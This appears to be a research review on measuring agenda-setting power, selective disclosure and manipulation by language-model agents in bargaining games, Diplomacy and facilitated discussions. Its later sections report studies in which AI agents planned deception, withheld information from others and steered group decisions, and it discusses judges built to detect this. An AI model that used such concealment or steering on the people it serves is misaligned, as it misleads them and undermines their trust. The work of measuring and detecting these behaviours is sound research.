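Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to one of the others. A chair who has no vote decides which two options the group votes on first, and the group then votes between the winner and the third.

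The chair wants A. If the voters are sincere, meaning they pick the option they like better in each vote, the chair should put B against C first. B wins that vote, then loses to A.

If the voters look ahead, the same order produces C. They know that B would lose to A in the second vote and that C would beat A, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and C. Voter 2 therefore votes against B, its favourite. To get A from these voters, the chair should put A against C first. C would then lose to B, so the first vote is in effect between A and B, and voter 3 votes for A to avoid B.

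| First vote | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | C |
| A against C | B | A |
| A against B | C | B |

The chair therefore has to know which voters look ahead, as well as the rules. Putting B against C first produces A only if voter 2 votes sincerely, and putting A against C first produces A only if voter 3 looks ahead. If voter 2 looks ahead and voter 3 doesn't, no order produces A.

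A test with a language model as chair would also have to measure how the voters behave. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a benchmark for this. For each election, software computes the outcome of every ballot the model could cast, then checks whether the model found an insincere ballot that gets it a better result.

### A chair who can wait and see

In this example, the chair announces the full order in advance. A chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote has more power.

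Suppose that C is the current arrangement, there are two rounds, and the chair likes B second best. She proposes B first. If B passes, she proposes A in the last round and wins. If B fails, she proposes B again, because A can't beat C, and this time B passes. Voters who look ahead see that passing B in the first round leads to A and rejecting it leads to B, so voters 1 and 3 vote for B, although voter 3 likes C best. If the order had been fixed, with B against C and then the winner against A, the same voters would have kept C.

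*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. With enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy, if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. She doesn't need to deceive anyone or commit to later proposals. In the paper's example with four policies, all three voters end up with a policy they like less than the one they started with.

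The conditions matter for testing the result on AI agents. One agent has to make all the proposals, and the talks need a deadline, because open-ended talks severely limit that agent's power. In the model, everyone also knows everyone else's preferences, whereas parties in the committee games keep their points secret. If nobody has a veto, problems about dividing money are manipulable, and three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. Choices along one or two dimensions, such as how much to spend on a single project, usually aren't manipulable, but Ali and colleagues point out that a setter can get around this by bundling the choice with other issues.

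### What the right to propose is worth

In many groups, different members get to propose at different times. The standard model of this is from Baron and Ferejohn (1989). An odd number of players, *n*, divide a dollar by majority vote. In each round, one player proposes a division, and each player is equally likely to be chosen as the proposer. If the proposal passes, the game ends; otherwise the players try again, but a dollar in the next round is worth *d* dollars today, where *d* is at most 1.

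Before chance picks a proposer, all players are in the same position and expect 1/*n* of the dollar. Rejecting a proposal is therefore worth *d*/*n* to each voter, and the proposer can buy a vote for that amount. It needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides its own and offers the remaining players nothing:

Proposer's share = 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n)

If *d* is 0.9, a proposer among three players gives one partner 0.30 and keeps 0.70. Among five players, it gives two partners 0.18 each and keeps 0.64. If delay does not reduce payoffs (*d* = 1), the proposer keeps 0.67 among three players and 0.60 among five.

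The proposer's share depends heavily on the voting rule. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024) includes a variant in which a proposal needs *k* votes out of *n*. If all players are equally likely to propose, the same reasoning gives the proposer a share of 1 − *d*(*k* − 1)/*n*. With three players and *d* at 0.9, requiring all three votes instead of two cuts that share from 0.70 to 0.40. These predictions also assume that players ignore the past, so nobody punishes a proposer for leaving them out.

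### What people do with this power

People often use less of their agenda control than theory predicts. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Alice, Bob and Carol have three rounds to divide a dollar by majority vote, proposing in that order. Suppose they get 20, 30 and 40 cents, respectively, if all three proposals fail.

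In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. Bob would therefore offer Alice 20 cents in the second round and leave Carol with nothing. Carol can foresee this, so she has no reason to hold out in the first round, and Alice can take practically the whole dollar. This makes Carol the easiest partner to exploit, even though she has the best fallback and makes the final offer.

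Agranov and colleagues ran games of this kind with students at two Californian universities. When Caltech students bought the vote of one weak partner, they kept an average of 77% of the money in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. In the three-round games, 62% of these offers split the money almost equally between the two partners. Across both universities, first proposers in three-round games received less than half of the money on average.

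As the games grew more complex, the other players gave more weight to fairness when they voted. Given those votes, near-equal offers to a weak partner were close to the best a proposer could make, so the proposers weren't simply making a mistake.

*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) finds that a chair can also gain where theory predicts no advantage. In their experiment at the University of Konstanz, groups of three voted on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Selfish members would vote down all three, so the order shouldn't matter.

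But people traded votes. A member whose proposal comes first collects the six points before having to return the favour, whereas a member whose proposal comes last has to support the others first and hope they reciprocate. In some groups a randomly chosen chair set the order, and in others a computer drew it at random. Most chairs set the order selfishly, and they gained from this, especially when everyone could see who had voted for what.

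Members whose proposals came late voted less often for the chair's proposal, mainly when the ballot was secret, but this wasn't enough to deter the chairs. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members. More proposals passed when a chair set the order than when the order was random, and each one that passed added two points to the group's total, so the chairs' self-interest didn't lower the groups' totals overall.

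### Turning the theory into scores

The comparison between a chosen and a random order suggests a score for AI agents:

Agenda score = (payoff with control − average payoff under a random order) ÷ (best possible payoff − average payoff under a random order)

This score is a construction, and none of the language-model studies described below uses it. Suppose that, in the three-voter example, A is worth 10 points to the chair, B is worth 5 and C is worth 0. A random order gives the chair 5 points on average. A chair who gets A in 70% of games, B in 20% and C in 10% averages 8 points, so its score is (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. A chair who wrongly assumes that the voters are sincere gets C every time and scores −1. With only 50 games in each condition, the 95% interval around the score of 0.6 would be about 0.4 to 0.8.

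Researchers should also report the denominator separately, because it shows how much the right to set the order is worth in that game. If the order makes no difference, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Researchers should find the best possible payoff by running every order with the same voters, since a theory about how they ought to vote may be wrong.

A similar score, also a construction, works for the right to propose:

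Proposer score = (actual share − 1/n) ÷ (predicted share − 1/n)

With three players and no cost of delay, the predicted share is two thirds. A proposer who averages half of the dollar scores 0.5. A simpler measure, the actual share divided by the predicted share, would give 0.5 to a proposer who always split the dollar equally and so made no use of its position.

The results of Agranov and colleagues show a problem with the prediction, because a proposer who faces fair-minded voters would get a low score for making sensible offers. A better benchmark than the predicted share would be the best share available from the voters in the test, which researchers could find by trying a range of offers.

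A low score can also mean that the agent held back. The score is closer to a measure of capability if researchers tell the agent to get as much as it can, and closer to a measure of propensity if they don't.

Neither score measures manipulation on its own. A chair who openly picks the best order for itself hasn't distorted or hidden any information, and voters who look ahead know what the chair is doing. The chair is manipulating them if it falsely claims that the order is random, or if it knows of a fourth option they would have liked and doesn't mention it.

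### Language models that control the ballot

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) tests agenda control in language models more directly. Three copies of one model each represent a different group, with instructions to get the best payoff for that group. In the main experiments, one representative publicly asks for a plan, a second chooses the only offer, and all three vote on it. If the offer fails, every group gets its fallback. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

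| Plan | Agenda setter | Party that made the request | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The vote had to be unanimous. One party had asked for a deal that helped everyone, but the setter proposed the plan that would give itself 77 points. That party voted no, and the setter got 41 points. The setter could have had 57 with the other compromise. Someone who looked only at the votes would conclude that the party voting no had blocked a deal, and would miss its earlier request.

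The agenda score described above can be applied here by replacing the random order with a random choice of plan. If each party votes for any plan that gives it a gain, a randomly chosen plan would have given the setter 47.5 points on average. The setter's score is therefore (41 − 47.5)/(57 − 47.5), or about −0.7, which shows how badly it used its position. Under majority rule, the same offer would have passed with the third party's vote, and the score would have been 1.

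This game was typical. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 such games twice, once with an extra display that counted how many groups would gain from each plan. Both times, the setter received a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. The number of games ending in an agreement that benefited everyone rose from six without the counts to 31 with them, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

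Even with the counts, the setter offered the compromise that gave it the highest payoff in only 14 of the 60 games. Choosing among the four plans at random would have selected it in 15 games on average. In 17 games, the setter offered the requested compromise, perhaps as a concession or because the display showed the same count for both compromises.

The voters were much more predictable. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose from each of the other 83 voted against it. But they saw a direct comparison of their own payoffs and had only one vote to cast, so they didn't need to look ahead.

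Qwen's poor results seem to come from neglecting what the other parties would accept. In a screening test, it found its own best plan in 11 of 12 cases and cast all 12 deciding votes correctly. A low agenda score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave if it could predict the votes.

Fuad Ali also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare voting rules in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had two versions, one with the other parties' messages and one without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. In these games, the voting rule affected the results more than the other parties' messages did.

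In a follow-up without votes, Ali tested whether GPT-4.1 offered the plan that was best for itself among those that enough parties would gain from. This published measure of skill at agenda control doesn't depend on how generous the voters are. The model chose that plan 31.9 percentage points more often when it was given a count of the parties that would gain and told to assume that parties vote for gains. With extra labels on the payoffs as well, it did so in 30 of 36 cases. These experiments were small and used two models from 2025, and newer models may not need the help.

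### Who opens, who closes and who proposes first

In the committee game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, one party has an even stronger position because it both opens the talks and names the final deal. This may be a large advantage, but researchers can't measure it in the standard game. The role belongs to a designated party with its own point table, so a high payoff could come from the role, the table or skilful negotiation. Researchers could separate these by giving each party the role in turn and leaving the tables unchanged.

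We can also construct a quicker estimate from the point tables. Suppose the deals that could pass are worth 60 points to the proposer on average, the best of them is worth 85, and the proposer gets 75. The proposer has then captured (75 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 60% of what it could have gained over the average passing deal. This figure still mixes the effect of the proposer's position with its skill, but it accounts for how favourable the table is.

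Sarker and colleagues' game, TASMAN, removes the privilege because the parties take turns proposing, and the first deal to get four of the five votes becomes the agreement. A game lasts at most 15 rounds, so each party can propose up to three times. One party is secretly against any deal, so the other four usually all have to agree. This gives each of them something close to a veto and should leave a proposer with little power.

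Sarker and colleagues used the same proposer orders in every condition, which makes their comparisons fairer but means they didn't test the effect of order. Their records might still contain evidence of it. In the main setting, without trust scores, successful games took an average of 12.7 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.4 with Grok 4.1 Fast. In round 15, voters can only take the deal or accept their fallback, so the last proposer is in much the same position as the setter in Fuad Ali's games. If position matters in TASMAN, parties that propose near the end should do better.

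Voters' mistakes could exaggerate a proposer's apparent power. GPT-5.4-Mini without its reasoning mode reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but Sarker and colleagues report a rate of 67.8% for invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its fallback. A proposer facing such voters would look powerful whatever it offered.

Some software for group discussions gives one agent a less visible advantage. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) explains that the MALLM framework adopts the first agent's solution if agents that decide by voting run out of rounds without reaching a decision. The first agent could then win by preventing a decision, even if it persuaded nobody.

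The largest test of proposal order covers only two parties. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models each bargained with copies of themselves 240 times over a supply contract. The buyer made the first offer in half of these negotiations. Buyers got 54.1% of the gains when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. Proposal order explained practically none of the variation in the split. The level of patience that the prompt assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain.

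Liang and Xu found that buyers got 1.3 percentage points more by proposing first, which is less than Rubinstein's bargaining model predicts. In that model, two parties take turns making offers, and each values a deal less the later it comes. If the first proposer has discount factor *d* and the other party has *e*, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − *e*)/(1 − *de*). Averaged over the four combinations of patience that Liang and Xu used, a buyer should get about 8 percentage points more by proposing first. The benchmark isn't exact, because the seller in their game doesn't know how much demand the buyer expects. The result also doesn't carry over to committees, where a proposer can gain by leaving someone out of the winning coalition.

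### Speaking first without formal power

An agent may gain from speaking first even if it has no special right to propose. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested this with groups of three models that discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds and decided by majority. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The researchers changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the other two.

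Each model also answered the questions on its own. The measure of influence covers only the questions on which the two sides had disagreed and the group ended up with one side's answer. The stronger model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group gave its answer. Across ten pairings of models, the stronger model had much less influence and the groups were less accurate when it spoke last.

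Other results are less consistent. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened a debate won significantly more often than chance. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. On three topics, all the agents leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first, but mainly in the early rounds. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

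Speaking first can be a disadvantage. In *CalBench* (2026), language models schedule meetings while trying to keep their calendars private. First speakers lost more privacy than later ones (4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's scale) and had nearly the same costs (1.84 against 1.86). They often had to suggest times before they knew how much the others would reveal. A first-speaker advantage in debates is therefore weak evidence that an agent would gain by opening a negotiation.

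### When an AI facilitator runs the discussion

A facilitator has no vote but can influence what a group talks about. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of three people, who had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. Their choices affected how the researchers distributed a real fund of $7,200. In the main comparison, 225 groups each completed three rounds in random order: one with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that followed a set of discussion principles. Gemini 2.5 Flash played both facilitators.

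The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made participants' unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them.

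They call this effect "steering" but treat the analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, since its p-values are below 0.001 and would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. The evidence would be weaker if the test counted each participant separately, because three people who have just talked to one another don't choose independently.

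The study therefore measures steering only in the sense that it shows a facilitator changed the result, compared with discussions without one. It doesn't show how well a facilitator can pursue a goal, because nobody gave it a favourite charity. Researchers could measure that by secretly giving the facilitator a randomly chosen favourite for each group. The facilitator's power would be the extra share a charity gets when it is the favourite, compared with groups where another charity is.

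People generally preferred having a facilitator, and many praised it for making the discussion more inclusive, although it didn't make participation more equal. Participants' ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect steering.

### Looking for an agenda in Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no chair and no votes on plans, so researchers can look only for informal agenda-setting. They could count how often each player is the first to raise a plan, or how often the players adopt that player's plan.

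The first count needs a definition of a plan. It could be a set of orders for at least two players, such as Russia sending a fleet to the Black Sea while Austria attacks Bulgaria. Even then, proposing a plan first may be very weak evidence of agenda control. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, all players write at the same time, so Russia and Austria may propose the same attack in the same round without seeing each other's messages. Some plans are also so obvious that both players would have thought of them anyway. And since most talks are private, Austria may have heard the idea from Italy before Russia mentioned it.

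Counting adopted plans comes closer to measuring influence, but it also gives players credit for suggesting what the others already want. In Yao and colleagues' games, o1 had by far the highest acceptance rate for its proposals, yet it finished with fewer centres when the players could negotiate than when they couldn't. An agent that offers peace to everyone may appear to set the agenda because its proposals are accepted, even though its rivals decide where the fighting happens.

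Xu and colleagues' method suggests a better test, though this one is also hypothetical. Each player would record a preferred joint plan before the talks, much as people entered their planned orders in the games with Cicero. Researchers would keep only the cases in which two players want incompatible plans, then check which plan the final orders follow. This way, a player gets no credit for a plan that both players wanted from the start. Replaying the games without a player's messages would show how often its plan would have won anyway.

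To measure the advantage of raising a plan first, researchers would have to change the harness so that one player's opening message arrives before the other player writes. They could then replay the same moment 120 times with Russia first and 120 times with Austria first. The advantage would be the difference in how often Russia's plan wins between the two sets, measured with a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. All 240 replays would cost less than $20 at the price Duffy and colleagues quote.

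None of these counts measures what a player keeps off the agenda. If Russia fills the talks with plans against Turkey, Austria may never ask whether Russia is a threat. Researchers could count how often Austria considers a Russian attack in its private diary, with and without Russia's messages. They should also check Austria's orders, for example to see whether it leaves Galicia, on the Russian border, undefended.

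## Can selective disclosure be measured?

If England tells Germany about the French attack on Burgundy but leaves out its own plans for Marseilles, a lie detector has no false statement to find. To measure selective disclosure, researchers need a record of what the speaker knew so they can identify what it left out.

### Twenty-four lies about not being sure

The Diplomacy games that Peskov and colleagues collected seem to offer some cases of withholding. Of the 842 lies that players admitted to, *Should I Trust You?* puts 24 in a category called "withholding information". (The printed categories add up to 824, not 842. Someone may have swapped two digits when working out how many lies fitted no category.)

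But these 24 messages are not really omissions. The category consists of lies that contain "no idea" or "not sure" and no keyword about moves or trust. One reads "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about." If the player had already decided, this is an ordinary lie about their state of mind. Another starts with "Not sure what your plan is" and then lists three supply centres that the sender claims to be covering, so the sender is offering information rather than withholding it.

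Better sorting wouldn't solve the problem, because the players' labels miss most omissions. Players labelled messages, so a player who stayed silent had nothing to label. Under the definition of lying the researchers gave them, players could also leave the important part out of a true message and honestly label the message as true. The figure of 24 is therefore almost useless as a measure of how often players withheld information.

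### When silence gives the secret away

Hiding a fact doesn't always help the speaker. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed that if a speaker can prove a fact and the listener notices the omission, the listener should assume the fact is unfavorable to the speaker.

Suppose a supplier's parts are worth $10, $20 or $30 to a buyer, with equal probability. The supplier has a certificate that proves their quality, and the buyer pays whatever it expects the parts to be worth. If suppliers never showed their certificates, the buyer would pay $20. A supplier with $30 parts would earn more by showing its certificate. The buyer would then know that a silent supplier has parts worth $10 or $20, and would pay only $15. That gives a supplier with $20 parts a reason to show its certificate too. The buyer can then infer that a silent supplier has $10 parts and pays $10, so the supplier gains nothing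 by staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

It suggests a simple measure, which is a construction:

Gain from silence = what the listener pays after silence − what it would pay if it knew the fact

In the example, a supplier that hides facts from such a buyer gains nothing if it is the worst supplier and loses otherwise.

The argument fails if the buyer can't be sure that the supplier has a certificate. Suppose half of all suppliers have none, whatever the quality of their parts. The silent suppliers are then the half without certificates, whose parts are worth $20 on average, and the one sixth who have a certificate for $10 parts. The buyer should pay them

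(1/2 × 20 + 1/6 × 10) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = $17.50

A supplier that hides a certificate for $10 parts now gains $7.50, because the buyer can't tell it from a supplier with no certificate. This is why saying "I'm not sure yet" can be useful in a negotiation.

The argument also fails if the buyer doesn't think about why the supplier is silent. Such a buyer would pay $20, and the worst supplier would gain $10. The gain from silence therefore depends on the listener as well as the speaker, just as success at persuasion does.

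Finally, unravelling requires proof, which Diplomacy players don't have. In the Peskov games, one player wrote "I can't share screenshots apparently, but that's true" in a message they marked as a lie.

### Choosing what the other side learns

A proposer can also decide what the other parties learn before they vote. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies how much this adds to the proposer's power. Its main example is an interest group that drafts a bill and also lobbies the legislator whose approval the bill needs.

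The current policy is at 0 on a scale, and the proposer wants 1. The other party can veto any change but doesn't know which policy would be best for it, and neither does the proposer. The proposer can commission any study of the question. If both the vetoer's loss and the proposer's loss grow with the square of the distance from their ideal policies, the vetoer accepts a proposal *p* above 0 whenever

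p ≤ 2 × the vetoer's expected ideal policy

Suppose the vetoer's ideal policy is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The table shows the best proposal under three kinds of study. The last row is calculated from the model.

| What the vetoer learns | Best proposal | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing above 0 can pass | – |
| Its exact ideal policy, which the proposer doesn't see | 2/3 | 1/3 |
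| Only whether its ideal policy is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The same proposal passes twice as often when the vetoer learns only roughly what its ideal policy is. If the study shows only that this ideal is above −1/3, the vetoer expects it to be about 1/3 and accepts a proposal of 2/3. In half of these cases, it would have vetoed the proposal if it had known its exact ideal.

Kim and colleagues prove that with this kind of loss for the vetoer, the proposer can always do as well as possible with either a two-outcome study or no study. Nobody lies, and the vetoer interprets the result correctly. When the vetoer approves the proposal, it expects to be exactly as well off as under the current policy, but it loses the benefit of a fully informed choice.

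Researchers could give a language model the proposer's role and score how close it comes to this optimum, although nobody seems to have done so. The test would measure how well the language model chooses what to find out. It wouldn't measure the concealment of known facts, because the proposer in this setup starts out as ignorant as the vetoer and can't hide the study's result.

### Counting who heard what

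The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) created a design that gives researchers a full list of what each party knows. In their experiment, groups of students chose among candidates for student body president. Each member read only part of the information, which made the best candidate look weaker than a rival. This arrangement is called a hidden profile. Most groups failed to choose the best candidate, though the members had no reason to deceive one another, so a failure to share facts isn't in itself evidence of manipulation.

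Researchers can turn the design into a measure of selective disclosure by giving one party a private interest. Suppose three parties, A, B and C, have to choose a northern or a southern site for an airport, and all the facts are equally important. Everyone knows three facts for the north. A and B each know a different fact for the south. C knows two more for the north and four more for the south, and would profit from the northern site. Each party alone has more facts for the north, but together they have five for the north and six for the south.

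A constructed score for what C tells another party is

Slant = share of favourable facts told − share of unfavourable facts told

The table assumes that C tells A and B the same things, and that A and B share their own facts and choose the site with more facts in its favour.

| What C tells A and B | Slant | Facts for north and south | Site A and B choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 1 − 1 = 0 | 5 and 6 | South |
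| Both northern facts, one southern | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 5 and 3 | North |
| Nothing | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 and 2 | North |

C gets its preferred site with a slant of zero if it shares nothing, so researchers should also report how many facts C shared. They should calculate the slant separately for each recipient. If C tells A everything and B only the northern facts, its average slant is 0.5, which doesn't show that C treated them differently.

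One conversation is weak evidence, because if C had picked three of its six facts at random, it would have chosen both northern facts and one southern fact 20% of the time. Random picks would produce this result in all of five separate games only about once in 3,000 tries. A model might also favor certain facts for an innocent reason, such as that they came first in its prompt. Researchers can check this by giving C an interest in the southern site and leaving the facts unchanged. If C then starts withholding the northern facts, its own interest is the likely reason.

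Some existing games come close to this design. *Four Bridges* (2026), for example, gives one agent private information about the environment, lets the agents write to each other freely, and assigns no agent a deceptive role.

### An experiment that scores silence

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure planned silence directly in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a paper for ICML 2026. Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the method in detail.

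Four copies of GPT-5.4 play scouts for a settlement that uses one unit of food and one of water per round. Each scout starts in a different region and sees only the region it is in. Each round, a random event such as a gold discovery or an approaching drought occurs in one region, and only the scouts there see it. Each scout writes a private plan and can send one public and one private message. It then moves, gathers resources, delivers them to the settlement or stays put. Everyone loses if the settlement runs out of food or water within ten rounds.

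Each scout also has a one-sentence goal. In the aligned games, all four must ensure that the settlement survives. In the competitive games, each must finish with more resources than the others. In the mixed games, two scouts have the aligned goal, one has the competitive goal, and one must visit every region. Shi and colleagues ran 50 games of each kind, for a total of 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent in one round).

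Software compared the messages with what their senders had seen, and a language model judged whether any deception was planned. The table's figures, except those in the first column, are shares of agent-rounds or counts per 100 agent-rounds. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Goals | Deceptive share of messages | Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | Unplanned deception | Planned deception | Planned, with no deceptive message |
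|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 23.25 | 20.10% | 4.75% | 2.9% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 14.20 | 12.20% | 10.15% | 8.6% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 7.95 | 6.15% | 24.65% | 22.9% |

The second column shows what Shi and colleagues call deception per opportunity, which counts every agent-round as an opportunity, even if the agent knew nothing worth hiding. Most of the gap between 23.25 and 7.95 comes from how much the agents talked. Aligned agents sent 0.86 messages per agent-round, and competitive agents sent 0.41. By contrast, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses games with fixed payoffs, so software can calculate in advance how each broken promise would affect the speaker and the group.

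### What "deception" means in this experiment

The finding that cooperative agents deceive more than competitive ones depends on an unusual definition of deception, which counts any report on a region the agent has never visited as fabrication, even if the agent accurately repeats what another agent told it. Suppose one scout finds five gold in the Mines and tells a second scout, who passes this on. The second scout's report is true and useful, but the software labels it deceptive. Scouts who are trying to help the group probably pass on more information, so this rule may inflate the deception rate for cooperative agents in particular.

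Many of the other fabrications look like mistakes. In one example, an aligned agent running on a smaller model reported three units of water in a region that had none. It had no reason to lie, and Shi describes such errors as confabulation under uncertainty. The experiment also didn't measure whether the other agents believed the reports. The 28.65% is therefore best read as the share of reports that add to or contradict what the sender saw. It can't be compared with the rate of lies that Diplomacy players admitted to, or with rates of broken promises.

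The same rules fail to flag real selective disclosure. They count a message as an omission only if the agent has seen an event and explicitly denies that anything happened. If a scout sees that water has been found and that a severe drought is coming, but reports only the water, the software labels the message truthful.

Planned silence is closer to what selective disclosure usually means. To find it, a second copy of GPT-5.4 acts as a judge, reading each agent's private plan and a short description of its messages, such as "No messages sent". If the agent planned to withhold information and sent nothing, the round counts as planned deception. By this measure, competitive agents planned deception without sending a deceptive message about eight times as often as aligned agents. Competitive agents sent nothing in at least 58% of agent-rounds, well above the 22.9% in the last column, so the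 judge didn't treat every silence as deceptive.

But the judge isn't shown the information the agent had. So it can count a scout as a planned deceiver for writing that it will keep its inventory private and then sending nothing, even if that inventory is empty. Shi reports that a manual review found fewer than 5% of the judge's positive findings to be wrong, but doesn't say how many cases were reviewed or how many positives the judge missed.

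The prompt may also have encouraged the agents to withhold information. In every round, it told them to think about what was in their interest "to share or keep private" and asked for a strategy that included what they wouldn't share, although Shi and colleagues say that no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. A model that follows this instruction will write the kind of sentence the judge looks for. All three groups got the same instruction, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but it could raise all the rates. Rerunning the games without it would show by how much.

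The rates also seem to depend heavily on the version of the classifier. An appendix to the thesis lists games with the same model, goals, survival rates and message counts, but puts planned deception among competitive agents at 42.35% instead of 24.65%. It also puts their share of deceptive messages at 17.51% instead of 21.65%, below the mixed group rather than above it. In both versions, aligned agents have the most deceptive messages and the least planned deception, so that contrast is more reliable than any single percentage.

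Shi and colleagues conclude that planned deception shifts from false promises to withholding when agents are free to stay silent. They compare their results with games like those in *When Agents Lie* (2026), in which agents write a private plan before making a public announcement. In the thesis's version of those games, private plans often described more than 90% of broken commitments in advance. But those games used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, so the models differed as well as the rules. The percentages also have different denominators. Of the agent-rounds with any deception in the competitive games, 80% involved planned deception, which is much closer to 90% than the 24.65% figure is. A better test would have the same model play the same game with and without the option to stay silent.

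The existing logs might support a more direct measure, because they record every event each scout saw. A competitive scout has good reason to hide a gold discovery but less reason to hide a drought that threatens everyone's water. Researchers could compare how often competitive scouts report each kind of event and check whether the difference disappears for aligned scouts.

### What Diplomacy players can hide

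Diplomacy is less suited to such tests because the board and all past orders are public. Players can withhold only their intentions and what others have told them in private.

With a full log, researchers could still list what each player knew. Before the attack on Marseilles, for example, England knew that France planned to attack Burgundy, that Italy was willing to support an attack on Marseilles, and that England itself intended to make that attack. If England told Germany only about the French plan, Germany heard one of the three facts. France already knew its own plan but heard neither of the other two facts. The gaps in what Germany and France knew both favoured England, and France might have defended Marseilles if it had heard either of the facts it was missing.

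Some entries in these lists would be doubtful. Italy may have been bluffing, in which case England knew only what Italy had said. England may not have decided on the attack until after it had spoken to France. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, the models' private summaries could help date such decisions and could show whether a model still had a fact it failed to pass on.

A gap in the log may reflect a technical failure rather than an agent's choice to stay silent. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) found that a limit on response length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed actions. This made the published results for Kimi K2 invalid. Failed replies leave similar gaps in the Diplomacy harness's logs, so researchers would have to exclude these failures before counting silence.

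Honest players also keep some plans private, so researchers could use replay to vary what England gains by staying silent. In every run, Italy would privately tell England that it is about to attack France. In half the runs, Italy would also offer to help England take Brest afterwards. If England warns France less often when it has this offer, the difference measures how much self-interest affects what England discloses.

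## Can playing allies against one another be measured?

England can profit from a war between France and Germany without fighting in it. To show that England played the two against each other, a researcher has to establish that France and Germany trusted each other less or cooperated less than they otherwise would have, that England's messages caused this, and that England gained from it. If the war began over Burgundy before England wrote to anyone, England's messages didn't cause it and any gain was luck. If England's rumours started the war but the winner then invaded England, England turned the two against each other but did not gain from it.

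### Profiting from a quarrel

The sociologist Georg Simmel (1908) similarly described a third party who happens to benefit from a quarrel between two others, for instance because both start competing for its favour. He treated a third party who starts the quarrel on purpose as a separate case, under the motto "divide and rule".

Some alliances are easy to break without manipulation. Suppose three players divide a dollar by majority vote, and A and B agree to take 50 cents each. C, who would get nothing, can break the alliance by honestly offering B 60 cents and keeping 40, without making A or B distrust the other. A can then offer C 50 cents, and so on. No split is safe, because a safe split would have to give every pair of players at least a dollar between them. The three pairs would then total at least $3, and since that total counts each player twice, the players would need at least $1.50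 to divide.

Other alliances break only if the allies lose confidence in each other. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) use the title phrase only for cases where a single actor deliberately exploits coordination or collective action problems among several others. One game they analyse is the stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating, but each prefers to play safe if it expects the other to back out.

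For example, suppose Austria and Turkey each get 6 points if both hold out against Russia. A player who holds out alone gets 0, and one who makes a separate peace gets 3 whatever the other does. If Austria thinks there is an 80% chance that Turkey will hold out, holding out is worth 4.8 points to Austria. If a message from Russia lowers that estimate to 40% and changes nothing else, holding out is worth only 2.4 points, so Austria makes peace for 3.

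### Promises that cannot all be kept

One possible measure pairs up the promises a player makes to different players and calculates the share of pairs that no single set of orders can honour. Suppose Russia promises Turkey to keep a Russian fleet out of the Black Sea, promises Austria to move the same fleet there, and promises Germany to stay out of Silesia. These promises form three pairs, and only the promises to Turkey and Austria are incompatible, so the score is one third.

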